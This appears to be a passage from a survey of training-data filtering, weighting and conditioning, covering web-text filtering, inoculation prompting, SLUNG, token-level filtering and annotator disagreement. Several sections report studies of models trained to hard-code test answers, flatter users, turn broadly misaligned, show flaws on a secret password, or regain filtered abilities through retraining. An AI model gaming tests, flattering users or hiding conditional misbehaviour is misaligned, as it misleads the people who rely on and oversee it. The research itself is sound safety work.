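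In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions of it.

| Filter | Text kept |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words, such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% |
| Little repetition | 45.3% |
| Classified as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb (these and similar rules combined) | 13% |
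| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb, minus duplicates and low-scoring pages) | 2.1% |

They trained models on each version for many lengths of time, often repeating the text. They then measured the average loss on three other collections: cleaned web text, educational web pages and synthetic text. Across the whole study, the models had between 15 million and 7 billion parameters.

With the smallest model, training on the full sample never caught up with training on the data from the four looser filters, even after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes. With 330 million parameters or more, the full sample started behind but eventually beat all five filters, and it did so sooner with larger models. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the full sample reached the lowest loss.

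The strictest filter left only 14 million tokens, which is very little for models of this size. But training on the full sample still gave better results than training on 100 million tokens that had passed this filter.

These results show what a developer with plenty of computing power could get out of a fixed amount of text. With little computing power, the full sample was the worst of the six choices.

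Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can handle good and bad text with separate parts of the network, whereas in a small model the two compete for the same parts. They prove a version of this for a simple linear model with r components that must learn k unrelated tasks. If r is at least k, the model can learn every task, and junk does no harm. If r is smaller, the model minimizes its average loss by learning the tasks that affect that loss most, so it may learn common junk instead of rarer good text. The proof assumes that the model can always identify the task from the input.

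### Adding junk on purpose

The researchers also added two kinds of junk to the full sample: made-up words of random letters, and additional web pages with their words shuffled.

Shuffled pages and random letters both hurt the smallest model, but the damage shrank as models grew. At 330 million parameters, models trained with added shuffled pages eventually did better than the model trained on the original sample alone. The only exception was the largest addition, with eight times as much shuffled text as original text, where the loss was still falling when training stopped. Shuffled pages still contain some information. If a page says that the capital of France is Paris, "France" and "Paris" still appear close together after shuffling. Random letters contain no information about language, but they barely hurt the larger models.

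Adding shuffled pages did not help where the model could not distinguish them from ordered ones. At the first word of a page, the model has no evidence of whether the rest will be in order. When the researchers measured the loss on the first token alone, adding shuffled text gave no advantage, and they do not expect this to change with larger models. Models trained with metadata had a similar problem with short prompts.

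### How far the result extends

With a 1-billion-parameter model, the full sample overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass when the sample had 670 million tokens, about three passes at 2 billion, and about ten at 10 billion. The training needed therefore grows faster than the amount of text. With an 80-million-parameter model, the full sample overtook RefinedWeb at the smallest size but showed no sign of doing so at the largest.

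Mohri and colleagues extrapolated these trends to a web archive of 240 trillion tokens. They estimate that training on the unfiltered archive would start to beat training on RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ operations. That is 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs, about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. They cite a forecast that runs will reach 10²⁹ by 2030.

They extrapolated very far, since the archive is 24,000 times the size of their largest sample. They made one estimate assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and another assuming four passes through the archive. Both give the same total compute, but for very different models. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the first implies about 17 trillion parameters and 42 passes, and the second about 170 trillion parameters.

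*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It found that the usual scaling formulas, which add separate terms for model size and amount of data, fit poorly when text is scarce and computing power is plentiful. Mohri and colleagues used a different formula but extrapolated in the same conditions. They still expect filtering to help developers with limited computing power, which at this scale includes every developer.

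### Repeating a small, good subset

A study of German text seems to support the opposite conclusion. Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026), in *Repetition over Diversity*, started with 496 million German web pages and selected pages that were coherent, informative or educational. They trained models with 350 million parameters on 100 billion tokens each, repeating the smaller subsets to reach that total. The scores are averages over six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and language understanding.

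| Training text | Unique tokens | Passes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 100 billion | 1 | 34.4 |
| Coherent | 100 billion | 1 | 36.5 |
| Informative | 65 billion | 1.5 | 38.0 |
| Educational | 33 billion | 3.0 | 38.6 |
| All three | 28 billion | 3.6 | 39.2 |
| Subset from another project's filter | 21 billion | 4.8 | 33.1 |

Training on the core of pages that passed all three filters scored 4.9 points higher than training on the random sample, and 5.1 points higher when the models had a billion parameters. The core still scored higher when the researchers doubled the training to 200 billion tokens, although that model went through the core seven times while the other kept training on new pages. Starting with random text and switching to the core halfway scored 37.6, less than using the core throughout.

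The last row shows that repetition helps only if the filter is good. Aynetdinov and colleagues attribute that subset's low score to the weaker models its creators used to judge quality.

The German results conflict less with those of Mohri and colleagues than they seem to. Judging by the average page length, the full German collection contains about 390 billion tokens, and the random-sample model was trained on a quarter of it, once. In Mohri and colleagues' study, a model three times as large needed ten passes through 10 billion tokens before unfiltered text gave better results than filtered text. Both studies therefore suggest that filtering should help under the German conditions. The German researchers did not test many passes through the full collection, which had already gone through deduplication and some basic filtering.

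### Removing the worst or finding the best

Many developers filter web text by training a classifier to distinguish a small trusted collection from ordinary web pages, then keeping the pages that score highest. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) examined what such a filter selects.

An ideal classifier ranks a page by how much more common that kind of page is in the trusted collection than on the web. Suppose forum answers make up 4% of the trusted collection and 2% of the web, while worked exam questions make up 1% and 0.01% respectively. The ratios are 2 and 100, so the classifier ranks exam questions far above forum answers, although the trusted collection contains four times as many forum answers. A strict filter therefore selects text unlike the rest of the web, and that text may not be a fair sample of the trusted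 collection.

The researchers trained 350-million-parameter models on filtered text, using several trusted collections. As the filter became stricter, accuracy on a benchmark of school science questions generally rose, but the loss on the trusted collection usually fell and then rose. With two of the collections, the strictest filters gave a higher loss than no filter. On one trusted collection, the models became better at predicting the most distinctive tenth of the text and much worse at predicting the tenth that most resembled ordinary web pages.

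Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that filtering is valuable mainly because it removes bad text, and they advise against selecting only a tiny, top-scoring subset. In one test, they divided web text into bands by quality score. Models trained on the middle bands predicted the top 5% better than models trained on the top 5% itself. The researchers suggest that the middle bands may be more diverse.

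Some of their other results fit this advice less well. When they treated the top fifth of the web text as a new trusted collection and filtered again, a model trained on the top 1% of the result answered 53.8% of the science questions correctly, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the whole top fifth. Very strict selection can still improve a benchmark score when enough text remains, and the researchers always kept enough that no model had to repeat any.

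### Compute, repetition and the measure of success

Repetition explains much of the disagreement. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, treat r passes through D tokens as worth

D × [1 + r₁(1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁))]

tokens of fresh text, where r₁ sets how quickly the benefit of repetition fades. Suppose r₁ is 10. The German core of 28 billion tokens is then worth about 91 billion after 3.6 passes and 157 billion after seven. The random sample provided 100 and 200 billion, so the core's better quality could easily make up the difference. After 100 passes the core is worth 308 billion tokens, and further passes add almost nothing. By then, a developer with more computing power can gain more from new text, even if it is worse. *InfoLaw* (2026) describes the same trade-off: the value of repeated good text falls towards that of poorer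 text the model has not seen.

Sedova and colleagues observed such a crossover. They mixed the highest-scoring pages of a web collection with ordinary pages from it and measured the loss on trusted text. At first the top 5% worked best, but after about 5 billion tokens of training the top 10% overtook it. By 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 with the top 10% and 2.80 with the top 1%. The top 1% contained only 26 million tokens and had to be repeated far more often.

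Nait Saada and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear relationship between the amount of computation and the best threshold. Their models never repeated text, so this fits the idea that long training favours looser filters mainly because strict ones leave too little text to train on without repetition.

Adding poorer text can also let a model benefit from more passes through good text. Sedova and colleagues found that a model could benefit from 15 to 20 passes through scarce text if the rest of its training was on fresh, ordinary text. The usual limit is about four passes when a model repeats all its data. This mixing is a form of weighting, because the good text makes up a larger share of training than of the collection. It lets a developer use poor text and still benefit from selecting good text.

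How good a filter looks also depends on which abilities the developer measures. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) found that a popular quality filter probably keeps too much material useful for reading comprehension and too little about programming. Combining the filtered text with separately selected code gave the best overall results. A filter may also remove text in dialects and cultural material that no benchmark covers.

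### Using part of a poor example

Filtering, weighting and conditioning each treat an example as a whole. *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (Wei, Pfaff and colleagues, 2026) instead divides each example up and trains a robot only on the good parts.

Their method relies on the way a diffusion policy generates movements. In training, the developer adds random noise to a recorded sequence of actions A₀,

Aₜ = A₀ + σₜZ,

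where Z is random and σₜ sets the amount of noise, and the policy learns to recover A₀. In use, it starts from noise and removes it step by step. Heavy noise hides small movements, so at high noise levels the policy learns only the overall plan, such as which bin to put a block in. At low noise levels the plan is already visible, and the policy learns details such as how to grip the block.

The developer trains on good recordings at every noise level, but on a poor recording only at levels where it resembles good ones. If the operator had the right plan but a shaky hand, the developer uses the recording only at high noise levels; if the movements were skilful but the task was wrong, only at low ones. To find the cutoff for shaky recordings, the developer can train a classifier to distinguish good data from poor, and take the lowest noise level at which it can no longer do so reliably.

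One experiment gave a robot 50 demonstrations of sorting red and blue blocks into the correct bins and 200 of sorting them into the wrong ones. "Filtering" here means using only the 50 correct demonstrations. The last two methods also indicated to the policy whether each demonstration was correct.

| Training | Blocks placed in a bin | Placed blocks in the correct bin | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
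| Filtering | 61.9% | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| Weighting | 87.2% | 26.0% | 22.7% |
| Ambient | 95.0% | 98.2% | 93.3% |
| Weighting, with sorting label | 91.5% | 98.6% | 90.3% |
| Ambient, with sorting label | 94.2% | 98.5% | 92.8% |

The robot trained on filtered data had learned where the blocks belonged but often failed to move them. The robot trained on weighted data learned from the larger dataset how to move blocks, but it also learned the wrong rule. The correct demonstrations had 90% of the total weight, yet this robot chose the correct bin only 26% of the time, close to their 20% share of the dataset. The weights may have lost their effect as the network learned to fit every demonstration. Byrd and Lipton found this with image classifiers, but Wei and colleagues did not test it.

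Conditioning on a label that showed the sorting direction solved most of the problem and came within three points of the new method. *π0.7* had similar success with quality labels for folding laundry.

The new method had a clearer advantage when the poor data had the right plan but jerky movements. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to avoid obstacles, the success rate was 46% with filtering, 60% with weighting and 66% with the new method.

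Wei and colleagues also tested their method on real robots, adding over a million recordings from other laboratories to their own. A robot trained only on 50 good demonstrations of clearing a table completed 68% of the task. Weighting added two or three points, and the new method did 12% better than weighting. With 150 good demonstrations, training on those alone gave 80%, and adding the other data made less difference. Poor data is worth most when good data is scarce, though each of these figures comes from only 20 trials.

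### When an error looks like a good example

Large language models cope with shuffled text because they can recognise it. Wrong labels are harder to spot. A photograph of a cat labelled "dog" looks like any other photograph of a cat, and a flipped preference pair contains two ordinary responses. The proof for the linear model assumes that the model can tell good inputs from bad ones, so it does not cover such cases.

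Mohri and colleagues accept this limit. They expect a model that often reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" to learn the wrong capital, whatever its size. To find out how common such errors are, they had GPT-5 mini check web pages related to exam questions in four subjects. Pages that supported the correct answer outnumbered pages that contradicted it by at least 12 to 1. This is reassuring for those subjects, but they were chosen for their rare keywords, and popular myths may be more common in other subjects.

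They also work out when a filter would help with such errors. Suppose that a fully trained model answers a question in proportion to the answers in similar training examples, and that a share P of those answers is correct. If a filter keeps a share b of the correct ones and a share a of the wrong ones, the probability of a correct answer becomes

P / [P + (1 − P) × a/b].

If P is 60%, a filter that keeps 40% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones raises it to 86%. If P is 90%, the same filter raises it to 97%. A filter that judges only the quality of the writing might keep 10% of both, which leaves P unchanged. If it removes a larger share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones, it lowers P.

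The pattern of the errors matters too. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) reports training small language models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that reproduced its data would give the correct solution half the probability. When the errors were random, the largest of these models, with 86 million parameters, gave it 59%. When all the errors followed one false rule, it gave 49%, showing no preference for correct solutions. One other false rule left a mild preference for correct solutions, which Krestnikov could not explain.

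In further tests on models with up to 3 billion parameters, the correct solution's share was 55% when the choice of error was unpredictable, but 43% when the models could learn to predict the error. Systematic errors therefore affected the larger models too.

Repeating a false claim has a similar effect. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on documents about 40 invented facts. The model accepted 8% of the claims with one document per fact, 28% with 100, and 32% with 500.

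Random errors in preference pairs mostly reduce the information in the data. *PaTaRM* (2025) reports that an ordinary reward model got steadily worse when 10% to 20% of its labels were flipped and did no better than chance at 50%. This agrees with the earlier formula, in which a label with a 50% flip rate is worth nothing. Using a larger model cannot help with such labels.

Below that rate, more data can compensate for wrong labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compared training on clean labels with training on 300,000 labels of which 33.6% were wrong. Both followed the same general trend, though the noisy results fit it less closely, and the researchers suspect that noisy training needs more comparisons. The errors were also fairly harmless, because most were in comparisons between responses of similar quality. The effect of wrong labels also varies by subject.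 In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models trained with many random labels still judged safety questions well but became clearly worse at reasoning and difficult chat questions.

The argument for keeping poor text is also weaker in fine-tuning, when a model that already knows the language learns from demonstrations how to respond. *ZGCM-1* (2026) compared three versions of a fine-tuning dataset. The strictest filter removed 45% of the examples and gave the best average score, 68.8, compared with 67.8 for minimal filtering. The difference is small, and the strictest filter did worse than a looser one on mathematics, but removing nearly half of the data did not lower the average score.

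Wei and colleagues' method of using part of an example has no direct equivalent for a flipped preference pair. A robot recording with the wrong plan still shows how to grip a block, but the loss on a preference pair depends only on which response scores higher, and a flipped label reverses that order. A developer therefore needs other evidence about which labels to trust, such as the trusted set that Driss and colleagues used to learn their weights.

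## Errors in the quality labels, and what the model retains

Some quality labels will be wrong, whatever evidence a developer relies on. Labeling a bad example as good and labeling a good example as bad are rarely equally harmful.

In the earlier example of 100 answers, A made up 16 of the 20 good answers and 24 of the 80 poor ones. Suppose ten answers chosen at random from one of these groups receive the wrong rating. The table shows how often the trained model would then give answer A.

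| Ratings | Filtering or conditioning | Weighting, 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 80% | 51% |
| Ten poor answers marked good | 63% | 49% |
| Ten good answers marked poor | 80% | 47% |

Filtering and conditioning reproduce whatever is labelled good, so poor answers with that label appear in the output. Marking good answers as poor at random leaves the proportions in the good group unchanged but makes the group smaller. A filtered model then has ten answers to learn from instead of 20, and the standard error of its estimate rises from 9 to 13 percentage points. A conditioned model also has only ten answers marked "good", but it still trains on the rest. Weighting loses only two points when poor answers are marked good, because those answers already had some influence. It loses four points when good answers are marked poor, because they then count for less, and it is much further from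 80% even before these errors.

### Inoculation prompting

Some of the best evidence on these errors comes from inoculation prompting, a form of conditioning that two teams introduced independently in October 2025. It is meant for fine-tuning examples that teach both something useful and something harmful, such as programs with clear documentation and a security hole. A filter would discard the useful part along with the flaw. With inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction asking for the flaw to each training example, then drops the instruction when using the model.

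Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that requesting the flaw in the training prompt works by making the flaw less surprising. Suppose a model gives a flawed answer a probability of 1% after an ordinary request and 60% after a request for the flaw. The loss on that answer falls from 4.6 to 0.5, so training puts much less pressure on the model to change how it behaves in general.

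In one test, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. When each example came with an instruction to speak Spanish, the trained model answered ordinary questions in English, but still often in capitals. They also used the method against emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. A single instruction describing the assistant as malicious greatly reduced this problem for three datasets. In the insecure-code test, instructions that did not mention the flaw had little effect.

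Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested four kinds of flaw:

- **Cheating on tests.** Every program in the training data passed the one visible test by hard-coding the answer. With two of the four instructions they tried, the trained model wrote more correct programs than it had before training.
- **A false clue.** Restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings in the training data, but low ones in the test data. The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy that the false clue had cost.
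- **Flattery.** The user's answer to a maths problem was always right in training, so the model learned to agree. Most instructions stating that the user was right made it less likely to accept wrong answers later. But changing one word in an instruction could remove much of the benefit.
- **Toxicity.** Four of five instructions made the model's replies to Reddit posts less toxic than a request for politeness at use alone.

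The basic method gives every example the same instruction, so it needs no quality label for each one. Some examples without the flaw will therefore come with an instruction that asks for it, which amounts to labelling good examples as bad. Wichers and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which none of the examples had the flaw. They found no significant loss of performance on any of the tasks, but the model trained on Reddit replies became worse at following instructions in general.

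The developer also has to know about the flaw in advance to write the instruction. In preliminary experiments on cheating and toxicity, the protection seemed to weaken with longer training.

### Stratified inoculation

If every example asks for the flaw, the model never sees how to behave when nobody asks. The flaw may then appear anyway, which researchers call leakage, and the model may tie the useful behaviour to the instruction as well. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, address both problems with stratified inoculation:

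1. Select a small group of clean examples, which show the wanted behaviour and almost certainly lack the flaw.
2. Pair them with a variety of prompts that do not ask for the flaw.
3. Give all the other examples the inoculation instruction.
4. Repeat the clean examples until they make up a quarter of the training.
5. Drop all the added prompts when using the model.

They tested it in six set-ups, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each set-up combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as French with capital letters, or technical vocabulary with harmful financial advice. Of about 5,000 training examples, 250 (5%) were clean. The table shows averages over the six set-ups, with each trait scored from 0 to 100. Leakage is the score for the unwanted trait when the prompt does not ask for it.

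| Training | Wanted trait | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Plain inoculation | 77.0 | 52.9 |
| Stratified inoculation | 83.5 | 22.4 |
| 250 clean examples, used once | 61.9 | 21.2 |
| 250 clean examples, used about 20 times | 80.0 | 16.5 |
| 5,000 clean examples | 84.0 | 15.8 |

Stratified inoculation leaked less than the plain method in all six set-ups and showed more of the wanted trait in five. It also did better on average than a version of the plain method that repeated the clean examples just as often, so the varied prompts contributed to the gain.

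The clean examples have to show the wanted behaviour as well as lack the flaw. In one test, French was the wanted behaviour and writing in capitals was the flaw. 90% of the training answers had both traits and were given under the inoculation instruction. The model scored 69 for French when the remaining 10% were in French without capitals, but 2 when they had neither trait, so in the second case it had learned to use French only when it saw the instruction.

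The last three rows of the table are forms of filtering. A developer with only 250 clean examples can repeat them to match the amount of training that 5,000 would give. Repetition leaked less than stratified inoculation in all six set-ups, and in four of them the two methods scored within three points of each other on the wanted trait. Repetition failed in the other two. With dangerous advice on extreme sports, the wanted trait scored 66 instead of 83. With financial advice, 287 of 600 responses were unfit for scoring, which Dymkiewicz and colleagues attribute to overtraining. Keeping the flawed examples therefore clearly helped in two set-ups, while filtering with repetition was a strong alternative in the other four.

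For the three set-ups with harmful advice, the researchers also asked the models unrelated questions. On average, 8% of the coherent answers were harmful after stratified inoculation, 23% after plain inoculation and 11% after training on 5,000 clean examples. The difference between 8% and 11% is within the margin of error.

### Flawed examples marked clean

Dymkiewicz and colleagues then tested stratified inoculation with wrong quality labels. They replaced part of the clean group with flawed answers, or part of the group given the inoculation instruction with clean ones, and measured leakage again.

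| Share of the group replaced | Flawed marked clean | Clean marked flawed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| 5% | 29.7 | 21.7 |
| 25% | 43.8 | 20.9 |
| 50% | 58.9 | 20.1 |

The difference is even greater per example than in percentage terms, because the clean group is smaller. At a 5% error rate, about 60 of the 5,000 training examples (counting repeats) were flawed but marked clean, and they raised leakage by seven points. In the opposite case, about 188 were clean but marked flawed, with no measurable effect. When half of the clean group was flawed, leakage was higher than with plain inoculation, so a developer with labels that bad would do better not to separate the examples.

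Training on a flawed answer to an ordinary prompt teaches the model to produce the flaw without being asked, which the method is meant to prevent. The opposite error, pairing a clean answer with a request for the flaw, only makes that request a less reliable cue.

Even an accurate classifier can contaminate the clean group when most of the data is flawed. Suppose 4,750 of 5,000 examples are flawed, and a classifier recognises all 250 clean ones but also passes 1% of the flawed ones. About 48 flawed examples then join the clean group and make up 16% of it. It is therefore better to select only the examples most certain to be clean, even if there are very few. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that repetition greatly reduced leakage even when only 1% of the examples, or about 50, were clean.

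The experiment probably understates the cost of marking clean examples as flawed. Both groups were kept at a fixed size, so these mistakes did not use up scarce clean examples, and they made the training data cleaner overall. The errors were also random, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss subtle flaws than obvious ones. A model trained on that classifier's selection could learn that subtle flaws are acceptable.

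### Behaviour that stays available

A conditioned model can still produce bad text when given the "bad" label. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to control tokens in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. In their view, these methods first teach a model to generate risky text and then try to suppress it, which is especially dangerous if the developer publishes the model's weights.

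Experiments with inoculation support the objection. The method made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested more likely to show unwanted behaviour on request. Stratified inoculation reduces leakage, but the trained models still show the flaw when a user asks for it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues cut this tendency to show the flaw on request by roughly half when they replaced half of the flawed answers under the inoculation instruction with clean ones. They also trained models to show the flaw mainly in response to a secret password, which a developer could remove from users' requests before they reach the model.

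The behaviour can also return when nobody asks for it. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), inoculated models gave misaligned answers 2% of the time without a system prompt, compared with 11% for models trained without inoculation. With some other prompts, the inoculated models' rate rose to 13%. A developer who tested them only without a system prompt would have thought the problem almost solved. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) replaced the ordinary wording with a learned token, but the models' behaviour still depended on the prompt.

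Conditioning shares this weakness with other methods. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), earlier work found similar hidden misalignment in models whose developers had diluted the bad data with harmless data or added harmless training afterwards. Comparing a model's internal states under different prompts may help developers find such cases before release.

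### Learning to read risky text without learning to write it

Wang and colleagues propose a method called SLUNG, which keeps risky text in the training data but does not reward the model for predicting it. Suppose a web page quotes an insult and then explains why it was offensive. The model sees the whole page but learns to predict only the explanation, which it can't do well without understanding the insult.

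In the masked version, the loss covers only the safe tokens:

L = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the safe tokens.

Another version, called unlikelihood, adds −log(1 − p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)) to the loss for each risky token. This penalty is 0.01 if the model gives the token a probability of 1% and 2.3 if the probability is 90%, so training pushes the probability down.

The researchers tested both versions of SLUNG on the last 4 billion tokens of training for OLMo 1B, an open language model. About 5% of this text came from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. With either version, a simple classifier using the model's internal states recognised toxic comments better than it did after ordinary training on the same documents. The SLUNG models also wrote much less toxic text than the ordinary one. Training only on the harmless sentences from Reddit did not improve recognition,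 which suggests that a model has to see toxic text to learn to recognise it.

In a second test, they fine-tuned the model on facts about invented authors and marked the authors' names as risky.

| Training | Answers that contain an author's name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Masked | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Unlikelihood | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The untrained model often copied names from the questions. SLUNG almost stopped the use of names and preserved most of the knowledge, but it lowered accuracy by six to seven points.

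Marking good text as bad does more harm in the unlikelihood version than in masking, because it trains the model away from normal language instead of only reducing the amount of training. When Wang and colleagues applied the penalty to sentences that were only possibly toxic, performance fell slightly, so they restricted it to sentences that the classifier scored above 0.99. Even then, the model became somewhat worse at predicting harmless Reddit text. Neither version protects against toxic sentences that the classifier misses, because the model learns to write those as usual. The researchers used small models and did not test whether determined users could still obtain risky text.

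### Filtering out a dangerous ability

Filtering answers the objection more directly, by not showing the model the risky text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested how well this removes an ability, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. They used a classifier to mark medical tokens, then either masked the loss on those tokens, as in SLUNG, or masked the loss and also replaced the tokens with a placeholder so that the model never saw them.

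Replacing the tokens worked best. The largest model filtered this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents was less effective, with a ratio of about 1/30. It also reduced knowledge of biology more for the same loss of medical ability, because many documents mix medical and harmless text. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in subjects far from medicine.

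Rathi and Radford simulated wrong quality labels by flipping some of the classifier's decisions at random. Their best classifier already mislabeled 11% of tokens, and flipping 10% of its decisions would raise that to about 19%. The first added errors weakened the filter most, and later ones mattered less because the filter was already much less effective.

A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold, which removes more harmful text but also more harmless text. Rathi and Radford found that larger models could still learn the harmless subjects well from what remained, so aggressive filtering brought them closer to the goal of learning everything except medicine. It still reduced general performance somewhat at every size tested, up to 521 million parameters. As with inoculation, letting bad examples through did more damage than rejecting good ones, provided that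 enough good data remained.

Filtering offers limited protection once others can retrain the model, because it can then learn the missing subject. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, restoring the medical ability took 13 times as much further training after token removal as after RMU, a method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. But the absolute amount can be small. *DETER* (2026) reports that about 100,000 tokens of medical text brought a filtered model back to the level of an unfiltered one. Training that also suppressed medical knowledge raised this to about 2 million tokens, which is 0.01% of the amount used in pretraining.

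### When filtering makes a model less safe

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that removing all unsafe text can backfire. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) with two classifiers and used the higher score, because they preferred rejecting some good text to missing bad text. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the data, gave them all the same safety training and some harmless fine-tuning on mathematics, and measured how often each complied with harmful requests.

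| Pretraining data | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|
| Everything | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe text, plus rewritten versions of risky text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals of harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why the behaviour is harmful | 20.0% |
| The same, plus tags on harmful text | about 8% |

The tags are control tokens scattered through unsafe passages. When the model generates text, a search procedure discards the continuations most likely to lead to a tag. Adding the tags only during fine-tuning left the rate at about 30%, which agrees with Korbak and colleagues' finding that markers work better when they are used throughout pretraining.

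Maini and colleagues think the filtered model complied more often because it had never seen harmful text and so had not learned how to respond to it. But their filter was so strict that it also removed text with scores of 1 to 3, which included sensitive but useful material about history. They did not report results for a filter that removed only the most harmful text, so their finding is weak evidence against moderate filtering.

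Rathi and Radford obtained the opposite result with medicine. After training to refuse medical questions, their model with token removal refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

They attribute the difference from earlier work on toxicity to what the filter removes. A model that has never trained on medical terms can refuse whenever it sees unfamiliar terms. Toxic text mostly uses words that the model also knows from harmless contexts, so the model can't rely on unfamiliarity to recognise it. This suggests that filtering suits specialised knowledge that the model should not have, but that a model needs some examples of abuse or harmful intent if it has to recognise them.

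A model may also produce unsafe output without having seen unsafe examples. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained image generators on collections from which a filter had removed every image it judged unsafe. The generators still produced some unsafe images, even with a different filter, so images the filter missed are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Fine-tuning on a collection that four automated judges rated entirely safe then raised the rate of unsafe images for every model, including those trained on filtered data.

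## Noise or disagreement: lost diversity and bias

Quality labels can also wrongly mark an unusual view as a bad one. If three of five annotators call a joke harmless and two call it offensive, the two may have misread it, or they may have understood it and been offended. Most methods of estimating reliability would lower those two annotators' scores in either case. Filters for web text carry a similar risk. They often score pages by their resemblance to text someone has judged good, so they can remove a dialect or a subject along with the junk.

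### Why agreement cannot separate the two

Two hypothetical annotators label comments as harmful or harmless. One is careful and makes mistakes on only 5% of comments, but disagrees with the majority on 30% of them. The other shares the majority's view of every comment, but is careless and makes mistakes on 32%.

The careful annotator's label matches the majority view when they share that view and record it correctly, or when they disagree with it and mislabel the comment by mistake. That happens 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 68% of the time. The careless annotator's label also matches it 68% of the time, so the two annotators' agreement scores are identical however many comments they label.

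| | Careful, different view | Careless, majority view |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority view | 68% | 68% |
| Departures from it that reflect a real opinion | 89% | 0% |
| Same answer when asked twice | 90% | 56% |

The Dawid–Skene procedure doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes that each comment has one true label. If most annotators share the majority view, it will estimate that both annotators are about 68% accurate. Weighting labels by 1 − 2ρ then gives both a weight of 0.36, although the careful annotator's labels should get 0.9 as a record of that person's own opinions. *NUTMEG* (2025) warns that traditional models of this kind can lead developers to mistake good annotators who disagree systematically for bad ones.

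Agreement scores also create a poor incentive to discard disagreement. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that projects reach high scores on measures such as Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two annotators, by removing the annotators or labels that diverge. The dataset then looks more reliable because it contains fewer opinions.

Repeated questions separate the two annotators in the example. Out of 20 repeated comments, the careful one would give the same answer on about 18 and the careless one on about 11. But the test misses careless annotators who answer consistently, and according to *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025), spammers on subjective tasks are often less random than honest annotators.

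The same study compared common methods for detecting spammers. Many were about equally accurate, but some were far more likely than others to remove honest annotators who disagreed. With most methods, removing more annotators narrowed the range of opinion but did not make spammer detection more accurate. Developers who use these methods should therefore remove very few annotators.

Another approach is to model the disagreement. *NUTMEG* looks for systematic differences between groups of annotators and treats the remaining disagreement as possible spam. In simulations, it recovered the correct labels for both a majority and a minority group, although the minority supplied only a quarter as much data. As the share of spam rose from zero to 25%, accuracy for the minority fell by about 4% on average.

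Real datasets may have too few minority labels on each item for this to work. If a fifth of the annotators belong to the minority and each comment gets five labels, 33% of comments will have no label from the minority and another 41% will have only one. It is hard to tell from a single dissenting label whether a group disagrees or one person made a mistake.

### Answers with no opinion behind them

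Some people answer questions about which they have no opinion, so an unusual label may be neither a mistake nor a different opinion. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which people asked the same questions months apart gave essentially random answers on some issues. Researchers call these answers non-attitudes.

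Ratings of chatbots contain similar cases. In the PRISM dataset, one person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which one person's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as opinions formed on the spot, for example about whether a neutral answer about a celebrity was balanced or evasive. Four looked like misreadings and one like a real but unsettled opinion. The researchers selected these cases for their large differences, so the proportions do not describe ratings in general.

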